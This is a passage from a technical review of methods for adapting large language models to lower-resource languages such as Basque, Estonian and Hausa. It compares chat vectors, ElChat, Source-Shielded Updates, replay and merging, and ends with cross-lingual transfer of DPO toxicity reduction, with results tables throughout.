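| + Basque text, instructions in both | 62.4 | 1050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, unadapted | 68.1 | not in the arena |
| + Basque text, English instructions | 77.5 | 1141 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.5 | 1153 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 1188 |

Training on Basque text helped most, adding up to 12 points of accuracy and more than 300 arena points to models that had no other Basque in their training. Adding instructions to the text raised the arena scores of models built on the chat version by almost 100 points, whatever the language of the instructions, but hardly changed their benchmark scores. A team that relied on multiple-choice tests could easily have concluded that the instructions didn't help.

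The language of the instructions made less difference than one might expect. Training on instructions in both languages gave the most consistent results across the three starting models, but the votes were too close to separate the top three 8B models in the table. The 70B model was trained without any Basque instructions, yet voters rated its Basque about as highly as that of the two commercial models. This is encouraging for languages that have enough plain text but no decent translation system.

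The most surprising result was that models built on Meta's chat version beat those built on the base version, in both benchmarks and votes. Teaching Basque first and instructions afterwards was no better than teaching both at once. The chat version's advantage seems to contradict Jindal and colleagues, who advise against continued pretraining of a chat model, but they trained on news alone, whereas the best Basque models were trained on instructions and plain text together throughout. The chat model trained only on Basque text did lose ground with voters, so the two studies are consistent on the effect of training on plain text alone.

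The models built on the chat backbone lost some English and Spanish ability as their Basque improved, with the smallest losses when the instructions were in English. They also kept some of Meta's safety training. With Basque text and English instructions, the 8B model gave unsafe responses to 24% of harmful Basque requests if it started from the chat version and to 44% if it started from the base version. Meta's unadapted chat model did so for 8%, though mainly because it understood Basque too poorly to give a coherent answer. These rates are rough, since all are multiples of 4%, which would fit a test with only 25 harmful requests.

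### Adding a chat vector

Each of these routes requires training on instructions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, proposed a shortcut that needs only subtraction and addition. If θ stands for all the weights of a model, the chat vector is

τ = θ_chat − θ_base,

and the adapted chat model is

θ_new = θ_adapted + α × τ,

where θ_adapted is the base model after continued pretraining and α sets the strength of the addition, with α = 1 in the original method. The developer of the base model has already paid for the instruction tuning, and often for preference and safety training too. The vector carries the effect of all of it.

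Writing the same sum in full shows why the models must share a base:

θ_new = θ_base + (θ_adapted − θ_base) + α × (θ_chat − θ_base).

Both bracketed terms are changes to the same base model. This matters because a weight's effect depends on the other weights it works with, and two networks of identical shape, trained separately, will generally store the same ability in different places. Adding a change made for one of them to the other is then close to adding noise. Even with a common base, the method assumes that the changes for Basque and for chat do not interfere much, which only testing can confirm. The matrices must also be the same size, so a team that has added tokens to the vocabulary has to leave the token representations out of the addition.

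Jindal and colleagues swapped vectors between neighbouring releases in the same model family, which did not always produce a large gain. The vector from Llama 3.1 8B raised the average score of the Llama 3 base model from 51.6 to 64.3, above the 62.9 of Llama 3's own chat version. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, at 1.5 billion parameters, the gain was at most half a point. Qwen's own chat versions beat their base models by only 1.6 and 2.4 points on these tests, so there was little to transfer. The weights of the two Qwen releases may also be less closely related than those of the two Llama releases.

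The sum also works in the other order. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) adapts models to Portuguese reports on well drilling. One of its setups trains a LoRA adapter on the base model and then attaches it to the chat model, which gives the same sum when α = 1.

In the original experiments, Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, and GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions on a 10-point scale. The model with the chat vector scored 7.03, while one trained on about 80,000 Chinese instructions instead scored 6.13. Doing both gave 7.37. Starting from Llama's chat version and training on the same Chinese text and instructions gave only 6.46, but the plain text came first and the instructions after it, so the model may have lost some of its chat ability along the way.

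The vector's main defect is that it also makes the model revert to English. When Huang and colleagues added it to another Chinese adaptation of Llama, only 65% of the answers to the 80 questions were in Chinese, and on a set of safety questions only 20.9% were. This is a form of language confusion, in which a model answers in a language other than the user's. Halving the vector raised the share of answers in Chinese to almost 100%, but it lowered the quality score from 7.07 to 4.61. Training on Chinese instructions first and then adding half the vector produced a model that scored 7.89 and answered in Chinese every time.

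A chat vector also lets a small language community train the base model on its language once and then combine it with every chat version built on the same base. *Merge and Conquer* (Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues, 2026) tested this for Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish with Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Its main results come from taking a weighted average of the language-trained model's weights and the chat version's, which raised the Basque benchmark average of Llama's chat version from 49.3% to 58.4%. Adding the weight changes from both language and chat training to the base, as the chat vector method does, reached 61.5%, close to the 61.8% of the best 8B model from the Basque instruction study, which learned text and instructions together. On IFEval in Basque, addition scored 50.7%, compared with 46.8% for the jointly trained model and 40.0% for weighted averaging.

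The order reversed for Galician, where averaging scored 47.9% on IFEval and addition 35.0%. Llama's unadapted chat version scored higher than both, at 58.7%. On Qwen3 8B, addition kept all of the chat version's ability to follow instructions in all four languages, while averaging lost about 13 points. A fourth method, which discards the smallest and largest weight changes, left Qwen nearly unable to translate into Basque. Valero and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. Each trial takes little compute, so a team can try several methods, but it needs an instruction-following test in its target language to choose between them.

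### EstLLM, from plain text to chat model

In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) combined most of these methods for Estonian. They adapted two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B. Apertus is the more multilingual, with about 40% of its pretraining data in languages other than English.

Their main mixture for continued pretraining had 35.7 billion tokens, and less than a quarter of it was Estonian:

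| Content | Billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Estonian National Corpus | 8.6 |
| Synthetic English texts | 6.9 |
| Python code | 3.3 |
| Mathematics | 9.5 |
| Web documents with synthetic instructions added | 7.4 |

A warm-up of 12 billion tokens, 5% of them Estonian, preceded the main training to make the change of data less abrupt. In a trial with Estonian text alone, the chosen Estonian corpus gave better results than a web collection almost twice its size, which contained many poorly translated websites. Training on the corpus a second and third time raised the average Estonian score by less than a point.

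The later stages were mostly in English. Of the 766,000 instruction pairs, about 626,000 were only in English and 64,000 only in Estonian, and the rest involved both languages. The largest Estonian part was 46,000 questions sent to a public language advice service, with answers from professional linguists. Preference tuning then used only English data. Finally, Dorkin and colleagues added the chat vector from each developer's own chat version. For Llama, adding it at half strength worked best, and they left out the token representations.

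The table gives averages in per cent for Estonian and English. The first three rows use different tests from the last three, so averages cannot be compared between the two groups.

| Stage | Llama: Estonian / English | Apertus: Estonian / English |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 54.0 / 76.9 | 63.6 / 72.9 |
| Base model after the full mixture | 69.5 / 75.4 | 68.0 / 74.4 |
| Base model after Estonian text alone | 64.1 / 67.0 | not tested |
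| Developer's own chat version | 51.0 / 68.8 | 51.3 / 57.7 |
| After instruction and preference tuning | 57.6 / 63.3 | 54.7 / 54.1 |
| The same with the chat vector | 63.9 / 66.5 | 58.6 / 59.0 |

With the full mixture, Llama gained 15.5 points on its Estonian average and lost 1.5 points in English. With Estonian text alone, it gained less in Estonian and lost ten points in English. Text in other languages helped the target language, as in the Basque experiments with and without English. But the full mixture had about four times as many tokens, so some of its advantage may come from longer training. These runs also don't show whether the English, the code, the mathematics or the instructions helped most.

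The chat vector then added 6.3 points in Estonian and 3.2 in English. It improved instruction following most. On the Estonian version of IFEval, Meta's chat model scored 38.0%, the tuned Estonian model 51.7% and the merged one 61.4%. In English, the merged model scored 81.7%, slightly above Meta's 81.1%. The one clear failure was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The English score fell from 52.4% to 36.6% during adaptation, and the vector did not restore it. This accounts for the whole remaining gap in the English average, since the merged model is level with Meta's on the other five tests taken together.

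Surprisingly, Meta's chat vector improves performance in Estonian even though Meta's chat model does poorly in that language. Dorkin and colleagues suggest that the vector encodes instruction-following and reasoning skills that do not depend on the language, which would fit other researchers' findings of shared internal representations. The amount of tuning behind the vector probably also matters. Jindal and colleagues cite a figure of ten million annotated examples for Llama 3's chat version, more than ten times as many as in the Estonian team's set.

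Seventy-four students, nearly all of them native Estonian speakers, compared answers from pairs of models that differed in one decision. They preferred the version with the chat vector on every criterion, including fluency and grammar. In a public arena with about 15,000 votes across more than 50 models, the same two versions were only eight points apart, at 1384 and 1376. Among open models, the version with the chat vector tied for first place with several that are many times larger, because their scores differed by less than the margin of error.

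The students had no clear overall preference between the chat models trained on the full mixture and on Estonian text alone, although the models' benchmark scores differed by 13 points. Part of that gap may come from the format of the answers. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the Estonian-only model scored 77% as a base model, when it only had to rank the options, but 28% as a chat model, when it had to write its answer. That drop looks more like a failure to reply in the expected format than a loss of reasoning ability.

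### Why the weaker starting model ended ahead

Before adaptation, Apertus scored almost ten points higher than Llama in Estonian, but afterward it scored 5.3 points lower. Dorkin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability in the target language before adaptation poorly predicts its ability afterward. Their students also preferred the Llama-based model overall.

Continued pretraining on 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian, along with the rest of the mixture, was enough to cancel Apertus's head start but did not put Llama clearly ahead. Afterwards, the two base models had each won four of the eight Estonian tests. Nearly all of Llama's 1.5-point advantage came from one declension test, in which it had been well ahead before it was trained on any extra Estonian.

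The difference between the models afterwards probably came from their general ability. Meta's chat version of Llama averages 68.8% on the English tests and the Apertus chat version 57.7%, with a 20-point gap in school mathematics. Once both models could read and write Estonian, Llama could do more in the language, and its chat vector came from a stronger chat model. Adding the vector raised the Llama model's score by 6.3 points and Apertus's by 3.9.

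The recipe may also have favoured Llama. The team modelled its mixture on what Meta has published about Llama's training data and chose the learning rate in trials on Llama, then used the same settings for Apertus. Apertus might have done better with a mixture designed for it. For a language with far less text than Estonian, a base model's initial advantage in that language could also persist through training. But for a language with several billion tokens of decent text, these results support choosing the base model with the best reasoning and the best chat version, even if another model starts out better at the language.

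### Adapting a chat model from plain text alone

The chat vector requires a published base model, but some developers release only the chat version, as Microsoft did with Phi-4. Instruction data in the target language may also be scarce. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) reports that Aya, a large multilingual instruction collection, has only 472 hand-annotated examples in Burmese. The paper's three-step method, ElChat, starts from a chat model and uses only plain text in the target language.

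1. Add up to 10,000 tokens for the target language to the vocabulary and train the chat model on plain text. In their experiments, this changed only the token representations, the output matrix and the top and bottom two layers.
2. Merge each layer of the trained model with the same layer of the original chat model, to recover chat abilities that the training has damaged.
3. Copy back the original weights of the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation.

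A simple average of the original chat model and the version trained on the new language works about as well as the curved interpolation that Yamaguchi and colleagues mainly use. With equal weights, the average equals the original chat model plus half of the change from language training. The Estonian project instead kept all of the change from language training but only half of the change from chat training.

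Yamaguchi and colleagues compared ElChat with the chat vector in seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Telugu, using Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks in the target languages, such as summarising and translating, each method did better in half of the comparisons. ElChat preserved more of the models' English ability. Llama solved 58% of a set of English maths problems with ElChat and 33% with the chat vector, and it followed 47% of the IFEval prompts with ElChat and 38% with the chat vector.

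Two of the languages also had a maths test of their own. Here are the shares of problems solved:

| Model | Bengali: original / chat vector / ElChat (%) | Telugu: original / chat vector / ElChat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23 / 60 / 46 | 6 / 27 / 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 / 31 / 51 | 12 / 24 / 41 |

ElChat did better in three of the four comparisons, but the chat vector did much better for Qwen in Bengali. The chat vector also often did better on two tests of whether a model prefers harmless sentences to hateful ones.

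The third step is essential, though it looks trivial. When Yamaguchi and colleagues left out the copying, Llama's score on the English maths problems fell from 58% to 37%, about as far as when they left out the merging. Training on plain text had evidently damaged the few tokens that mark when a user is speaking. Even with all three steps, ElChat scored below the original chat model on most English tests, and its IFEval score was 16 points lower.

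ElChat is the method to try first when the developer has released only a chat model and only plain text is available in the target language. A team that has the matching base model and some instruction data has better-tested options. ElChat and the Estonian recipe have not been compared with each other, and only the Estonian recipe is supported by human votes in its target language.

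## Protecting English and other languages from forgetting

Adaptation can damage a model's general ability in three ways, and a team that tests only the target language can miss all of them. The model may get worse in English, or in a third language that is neither English nor the target. It may also still know a language but fail to use it when it should, which is called language confusion.

### English chat ability suffers most

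Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), who also developed ElChat, have since measured the first kind of damage on chat models in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. They trained the 7B and 13B chat versions of OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Each model was trained on 200 million tokens of plain text in one of five languages: Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo. When training could change all the weights, the 7B model's average score fell from 67.5% to 45.6% on English IFEval and from 44.5% to about 22% on a Python programming test. Its English MMLU score dropped only from 61.8% to 58.0%, so a test of knowledge alone would have shown little of the damage.

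A base model has no chat ability to lose, and a short run may hardly affect its English. When *BYOL* trained the 4B base version of Gemma 3 on Chichewa web text with no English, its English average fell from 65.2% to 64.6%. With a cleaned-up version of the same text, the average did not fall. The Estonian project's Llama base model lost ten points in English without replay, but that run used billions of tokens.

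### Third languages

There is little evidence on how adaptation affects languages other than English and the target, because most studies test only those two. The clearest figures come from Valero and colleagues, who trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each of four languages of Spain, with about 8% English in each mixture. They tested every copy in all four languages and English. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original model.

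| Trained on | Basque | Galician | Catalan | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | +13.3 | −2.7 | −2.4 | −2.0 | +2.1 |
| Galician | −3.4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −2.9 | −1.7 |
| Catalan | −3.2 | −4.3 | +1.8 | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Spanish | −1.9 | −1.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

All twelve third-language scores fell. The largest loss was in Galician after training on Catalan, although the two are related Romance languages. Training on Basque, which is unrelated to Galician, did it less harm. On Qwen3 8B, ten of the twelve scores fell, and the other two, Galician and Catalan after training on Spanish, rose slightly.

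Instruction following declined more than scores on these multiple-choice tests. Compared with Meta's chat version, the jointly trained 8B model from the Basque instruction study scored 6.6 points higher on IFEval in Basque, but 10.3 points lower in Galician, 6.8 lower in Spanish and 5.3 lower in Catalan.

Other studies support this but give less detail about individual languages. When Thede and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B on German without replay, its scores on multilingual tests were among those that fell most. They report only an overall score for these tests, which cover French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Arabic but also include German and some English. *What Causes Knowledge Loss in Multilingual Language Models?* (2025) trained on one language after another and found that Chinese and Japanese consistently caused the most forgetting of earlier languages. *Conditions for Catastrophic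 Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that instruction-following models were most vulnerable on language pairs where neither language appeared in the fine-tuning data.

How training on one low-resource language affects another is largely unknown. Yamaguchi and colleagues had separate models trained on Hausa and Igbo, but tested each only in English and the language it was trained on.

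### Answering in the wrong language

A common measure of language confusion is the line-level pass rate. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) defines it as the share of responses in which every line is in the language the user wanted.

Models sometimes insert characters from the wrong script even before anyone adapts them. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) tested large models on text in non-Latin scripts and found unwanted Latin letters in 5.1% of responses from Qwen3-235B and unwanted Chinese or Japanese characters in 2.3%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 1.1% and 0.7%.

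Adaptation can add to this in either direction. Adding a chat vector may make a model more likely to answer in English, while training on plain target-language text may make it less likely to. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how often their adapted 7B models mixed languages when answering English requests. The rate was 6.4% with a method that freezes about half of the weight matrices at random, and 16.9% with one that uses the target-language data to choose which weights to update. Asked in English how to look after a wooden table, a model trained on Igbo began, "To take care nke a wood table, clean ya na a soft duster".

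A model that answers in the wrong language may still know the right one. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned bilingual models on one of their two languages and distinguished a fast suppression of the other language in the output from a slower drift in internal representations. If larger models behave the same way, early confusion between languages should be easier to repair than lost ability.

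One way to reduce language confusion is to train against it directly. *TLPO* (2026) does this at the level of individual tokens, and in most of its tests this reduced confusion with less damage to accuracy than instruction tuning or DPO. Confusion should be measured before training against it. One model in that study already answered in Chinese when it should 99.7% of the time, and instruction tuning and DPO both lowered that rate very slightly.

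### Source-Shielded Updates: freezing what English uses

Yamaguchi and colleagues wanted a chat model to learn from plain text without losing its English chat ability. Before training begins, their method, Source-Shielded Updates (SSU), selects which weights to protect.

1. Run 500 English instruction examples through the model and score every weight. The score is the size of the weight multiplied by the overall strength of the input it receives: sᵢⱼ = |θᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is often active.
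2. Add up the scores in each column of each weight matrix, and freeze the half of the columns with the highest totals.
3. Train the remaining columns, along with all the token representations and the output matrix, on plain text in the target language.

A column holds all the weights that multiply one input feature, so freezing it preserves how the layer uses that feature. Freezing scattered weights lets the feature's other connections change. After fine-tuning on Igbo, the 7B model scored 67.0% on English IFEval with frozen columns, but only 45.7% when the same share of weights was frozen individually. Freezing random columns gave 56.4%, so the scores used to choose columns matter too.

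The table compares SSU with training all the weights and with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant, at a target rank of 8. Figures are averages over the five languages. Translation scores are in chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the other rows are percentages.

| Test | 7B: original / all weights / AdaLoRA / SSU | 13B: original / all weights / AdaLoRA / SSU |
|---|---|---|
| English IFEval | 67.5 / 45.6 / 66.9 / 66.9 | 76.3 / 44.8 / 71.9 / 73.0 |
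| English school maths | 79.6 / 60.8 / 72.1 / 75.2 | 85.3 / 74.0 / 81.3 / 82.2 |
| English safety tests | 85.1 / 79.7 / 82.4 / 85.0 | 82.1 / 73.7 / 79.9 / 80.5 |
| Translation into the target language | 20.1 / 30.7 / 19.9 / 31.0 | 22.4 / 33.6 / 23.0 / 34.1 |
| Reading in the target language | 33.4 / 39.3 / 31.8 / 40.3 | 37.4 / 49.2 / 36.5 / 48.6 |

SSU learned the target languages about as well as full training did and preserved far more English ability. On the English-only tests, its average relative drop in score was 3.4% for the 7B model and 2.8% for the 13B model, compared with 20.3% and 22.3% for full training. Only 1.0% of the SSU models' answers to English requests mixed languages. AdaLoRA also protected English, but it scored below the original models on reading in the target language. Even the best reading score is modest, since the test has four options and guessing gives 25%.

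The method needs little beyond ordinary training. Scoring the 7B model took 95 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with about nine and a half hours for training. The method also doesn't require the original instruction data. Using Alpaca, a public instruction set, gave nearly the same results in Igbo, and 128 examples worked about as well as 500. Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend freezing at least 60% of the columns if English matters most and less than 40% if the target language does. Implementers should also exempt the frozen columns from weight decay, the setting that spoiled an early run of the Indian-language project.

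The comparison may favor SSU somewhat, because Yamaguchi and colleagues did not search for the best settings for each method, and the Armenian experiments showed how much existing performance a lower learning rate can preserve. They also did not compare SSU with replay or merging. On the newer OLMo 3, full training on Igbo reduced English performance by only 5.9%, against 1.1% for SSU. Since SSU used English text to choose which columns to freeze, there is no particular reason to expect it to protect a third language that relies on other features. Adding examples in that language to the scoring set would be an obvious thing to try.

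### Replay on Demand: letting forgetting set the amount

Replay usually protects English when it makes up a large share of the training data. *Enhancing LLM Language Adaption through Cross-lingual In-Context Pre-training* (2025) adapted Llama 3.1 8B to six languages with at least half of the tokens in English, and found a significant drop in English performance for only one variant, which was adapted to Thai. But using half of the training tokens for replay is wasteful if a smaller share would protect English as well.

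Replay on Demand, from Thede and colleagues, adjusts the share at every step. It relies on loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Before the main run, the team trains a specialist copy of the model on the new text alone and records its loss on every passage of that text. It also records the original model's loss on every passage of replay text. During training, each candidate passage gets a score:

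- new text: current model's loss − specialist's loss
- replay text: current model's loss − original model's loss

The first score estimates how much the model can still learn from a passage, and the second estimates how much it has forgotten. At each step, the program draws twice as many passages as it needs, half of each kind, and trains on those with the highest scores. Replay starts near zero because the model has not yet forgotten anything, and grows as the model forgets. It also shifts towards the types of text the model is forgetting most.

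Thede and colleagues tested this on legal text and on one language, German. The original models already handled German, which is well-resourced, so the results may not carry over to Hausa. They compared the method with fixed shares of replay and with merging, which here means a weighted average of the original model and the one trained without replay. Lower is better for every figure in the table. The task drop is the average fall in accuracy, in points, over four groups of tests.

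| Method | Nemotron 12B: German loss / rise in general loss / task drop | Qwen3.5 9B: German loss / rise in general loss / task drop |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 1.793 / 0.407 / 9.6 | 1.793 / 0.420 / 10.8 |
| 17% replay | 1.810 / 0.122 / 6.7 | 1.796 / 0.035 / 5.2 |
| 32% replay | 1.813 / 0.077 / 4.9 | 1.807 / 0.019 / 3.9 |
| 65% replay | 1.872 / 0.051 / 2.9 | 1.867 / 0.007 / 2.9 |
| Merging, 60% adapted model | 1.912 / 0.186 / 2.1 | 1.853 / 0.188 / 2.0 |
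| Merging, 80% adapted model | 1.815 / 0.289 / 5.2 | 1.809 / 0.292 / 5.1 |
| Replay on Demand | 1.788 / 0.073 / 5.0 | 1.790 / 0.028 / 6.1 |

On Nemotron, Replay on Demand learned German better than any fixed replay share did, with about as little forgetting as a 32% share. It used 24% replay overall, a share nobody had to choose. On Qwen, the advantage mostly disappeared, as a fixed share of 17% reached nearly the same German loss with a smaller drop in task performance. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little.

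The replay data probably explains the contrast. For Nemotron, the team had the model's own pretraining text. Qwen's pretraining text is not public, so they used Nemotron's for both models, and a rise in loss on that text was a weaker sign that Qwen had lost ability. Anyone adapting Llama, Qwen or Gemma also has to work without the model's own pretraining text.

Merging looks poor when judged by general loss, but not when judged by task accuracy. On Qwen, the 60% merge beat 65% replay on both German loss and task accuracy, without any replay data. Thede and colleagues emphasise the loss results, but a team that cares about what its model can do should give the task scores at least equal weight.

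The schedule may also be risky for a language that is new to the model. In Elhady and colleagues' Basque experiments, Llama 2 needed English in the first steps of training, whereas Replay on Demand starts with almost none. Forgetting would raise the replay scores, but the unfamiliar language's scores would also be very high and might keep the share of replay low. Nobody has tested this, and a minimum share of replay at the start would be a sensible precaution.

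The method also requires about one extra training run to produce the specialist. A smaller model can be used to choose the passages instead. Passages chosen with a 4B model worked about as well for a 9B and even a 35B model as a fixed 32% share of replay.

### Merging during and after training

Merging can also reduce forgetting during training. Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging*, adapted Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to Bulgarian and German using Branch-and-Merge. They split the training data into slices, trained two copies of the model on one slice each, averaged the copies, and started the next round from the average.

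They model each copy's change in weights as an ideal change plus a random error with variance σ². Averaging K copies keeps the ideal change and cuts the variance of the error to σ²/K. With eight slices and two copies, the model also goes through four rounds in sequence instead of eight, so its weights move less from where they began, though the total amount of training stays the same.

In Bulgarian, Mistral did as well with this merging method as with ordinary training, and it forgot less. After instruction tuning, the Bulgarian Llama model beat Meta's own chat version by 10.9% in Bulgarian and 1.3% in English. These gains can't be attributed to merging alone, because the training also included up to 17 billion tokens of replay and 928,000 English instruction examples.

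The best evidence that merging helps third languages again comes from Valero and colleagues, who averaged their Basque model with Meta's chat version. The merged model scored 3.4 points lower in Basque than a model trained jointly on text and instructions, but about three points higher in each of Galician, Catalan and Spanish, where it scored close to or above Meta's chat version.

But averaging two models can also produce one that is worse than both, especially in a language where both are weak. The Spanish-trained Llama scored 45.5% in Basque and Meta's chat version scored 49.3%, but the merged model scored only 40.5%. Merging the Galician, Catalan or Spanish model into Qwen3 8B did similar harm to Basque, but this did not happen with Qwen3 14B.

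Merging works even less well for combining several new languages. When Valero and colleagues merged all four of their language models into Llama's chat version, accuracy rose in every language, but Basque gained only 2.4 points instead of the 9.1 it gained alone. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) merged models that had each learned to translate from English into one Indian language, and the merged models were unusable. With German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, which the base model already translated better, the merged models remained usable but lost most of what the separate ones had learned. A single model trained on all four languages did about as well as the separate ones, so a team with data for several languages is better off training on them together.

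### Choosing a method

For a team training a base model on billions of tokens, replay is the natural starting point. A fixed share of 20 to 30% is a reasonable first guess, which short trial runs can correct. Replay can only protect what it contains, so if the model must also serve French speakers, some of the replay should be French. Replay on Demand is worth its extra run mainly when the developer has published the pretraining data, or when a small model can select the data for a much larger one.

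A team that has only a chat model and plain text should try SSU first. It needs a few hundred English instruction examples and about as much computing time as ordinary training. If the team doesn't have enough memory for SSU, it can use LoRA instead. LoRA will probably preserve most of the model's English, but at a low rank the model may learn very little of the new language, so the team should check for progress in that language as well as for forgetting.

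Merging takes almost no compute once a model is trained, and it is the only one of the four methods that can help after the model has already forgotten. It is also easy to combine with the others. A group with one graphics processor, a chat model and 200 million tokens of Hausa could train with half of the columns frozen, average the result with the original model in three or four different proportions, and keep the version that does best on written answers in Hausa, English and its users' other languages. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest combining freezing with merging or replay but have not tried it, so the group would have to rely on its own tests.

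## Preference tuning with English data

English has large public sets of preference pairs, but most languages have none. Dorkin and colleagues tuned their Estonian model on English pairs because no Estonian set existed. A team can also translate the English pairs, or use a reward model (a model that scores answers) to rank new answers in the target language. How well English data works depends on what the preferences are about.

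### The DPO loss

For a request x, a better answer y_c and a worse answer y_r, Direct Preference Optimization minimises

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) ] ).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before preference tuning. Each log-ratio therefore measures how much training has raised or lowered an answer's probability, and the margin is the difference between the two log-ratios. The loss multiplies the margin by a constant β, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. With a large β, the loss approaches zero at a smaller margin, which keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

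Suppose training raises the log-probability of the better answer from −80 to −78 and lowers that of the worse answer from −70 to −73. The log-ratios are 2 and −3, and the margin is 5. With β = 0.1,

loss = −log σ(0.1 × 5) = −log 0.622 ≈ 0.47.

Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. In this example, the worse answer is still more probable than the better one, but its lead has shrunk from 10 to 5, and the loss depends only on that change.

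The loss would be the same if the better answer had dropped by 1 and the worse one by 6. DPO can therefore make both answers less likely and move probability to other text. The loss also has no term for language, so when every pair is in English, nothing in it directly keeps the answer to a German request in German.

### Less toxic text in 17 languages

The early positive result concerns toxicity, meaning insults, threats and other abusive text. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train several base models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation, to prefer the harmless one. They then tested the models in 17 languages, using about 1,000 prompts per language designed to provoke toxic text, and sampled 25 short continuations per prompt. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated every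 continuation.

The toxicity column in the table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity, computed with a separate multilingual model, is a rough measure of fluency. Diversity is the share of two-word sequences in the output that are distinct.

| Model | Toxicity: before / after (%) | Perplexity: before / after | Diversity: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
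| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 / 3.9 | 18.7 / 23.7 | 0.83 / 0.81 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 / 14.5 | 19.1 / 21.6 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 / 21.4 | 14.3 / 17.0 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 / 20.1 | 16.3 / 19.9 | 0.80 / 0.74 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8 / 23.2 | 15.8 / 18.3 | 0.78 / 0.66 |

Toxicity fell steeply even in the two Llama models, which saw little text in most of these languages. The larger models improved less than mGPT, probably because Li and colleagues trained them with a form of LoRA that changed under 2% of the parameters. Perplexity rose by 13 to 26%, though some of the rise may reflect the change of subject, since a calm sentence is an unlikely continuation of an insult. A higher learning rate removed more toxicity but reduced fluency further. Diversity fell most in Aya 23, whose continuations became noticeably more alike.

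### One set of neurons, several languages

Li and colleagues traced the transfer to individual neurons in mGPT. A neuron here is a unit inside a layer that activates when the model's internal representation matches a certain pattern. It then adds a fixed vector to that representation, which makes some words more likely and others less likely.

They first trained a simple classifier on English comments to find the direction in the model's internal states that separates toxic text from the rest. From the model's 196,608 neurons, they took the 100 that add vectors closest to that direction, then kept the 36 that were active while the model continued toxic English prompts. Several of the 36 promote words for the same idea in many languages. One raises the probability of words for women and girls in Spanish, German, French, Russian and Greek.

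Li and colleagues then directly reduced the activity of all 36 of these neurons, which cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 without further training. Increasing the activity of four of them made the model complete "I want to" with obscene text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. After DPO on English pairs, the 36 neurons were less active in every language tested. English training had suppressed components that the other languages also used, which fits the idea that languages share a space of concepts. However, the neuron experiments cover only one small model, which was multilingual from the start.

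If transfer depends on shared components, it should be strongest for languages whose representations are close to those of English. Li and colleagues measured this closeness with bilingual sentence retrieval. They took 200 prompts with translations, computed the model's representation of each, and counted how often the nearest English representation belonged to the right translation. In mGPT, retrieval accuracy correlated with the reduction in toxicity at r = 0.73, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech.

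Any team with a few hundred translated sentences can run the test, but it is uncertain how well it predicts transfer. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, used a closely related measure, the similarity of sentence representations, and found that it predicted transfer only for Gemma 2 9B. A language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, was a better predictor for both Gemma and Llama 3.1, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.6. Neither measure predicted transfer for the two Aya models.

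Neither study measured toxicity in a low-resource language, because Perspective API does not cover any. Neplenbroek and colleagues separately tested training against social stereotypes, with Maltese and Catalan among the languages evaluated, and found that English training transferred less well to such lower-resource languages. A Hausa or Yoruba model would therefore probably gain less from English toxicity pairs, but neither study shows how much less.

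### Harmless, but no longer in German

Neplenbroek and colleagues also repeated Li and colleagues' toxicity experiment on four chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and two Aya models), using the same English pairs of harmless and toxic continuations. DPO reduced toxicity in all four. Supervised fine-tuning on the harmless continuations alone made them more toxic, so the contrast with a toxic alternative seems essential.

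Their study also found that the training can make models less likely to continue in the language of the prompt, a problem that perplexity does not capture. They gave the models neutral sentences such as "The door was already open" in 20 languages and checked the language of the continuations. Outside English, Llama 3.1 stayed in the prompt's language about 81% of the time before the training and less often afterwards. In one example, the original model continued a German prompt with abuse, while the tuned model's continuation was harmless but not in German. The Aya models stayed in the right language as often as before but became less fluent.

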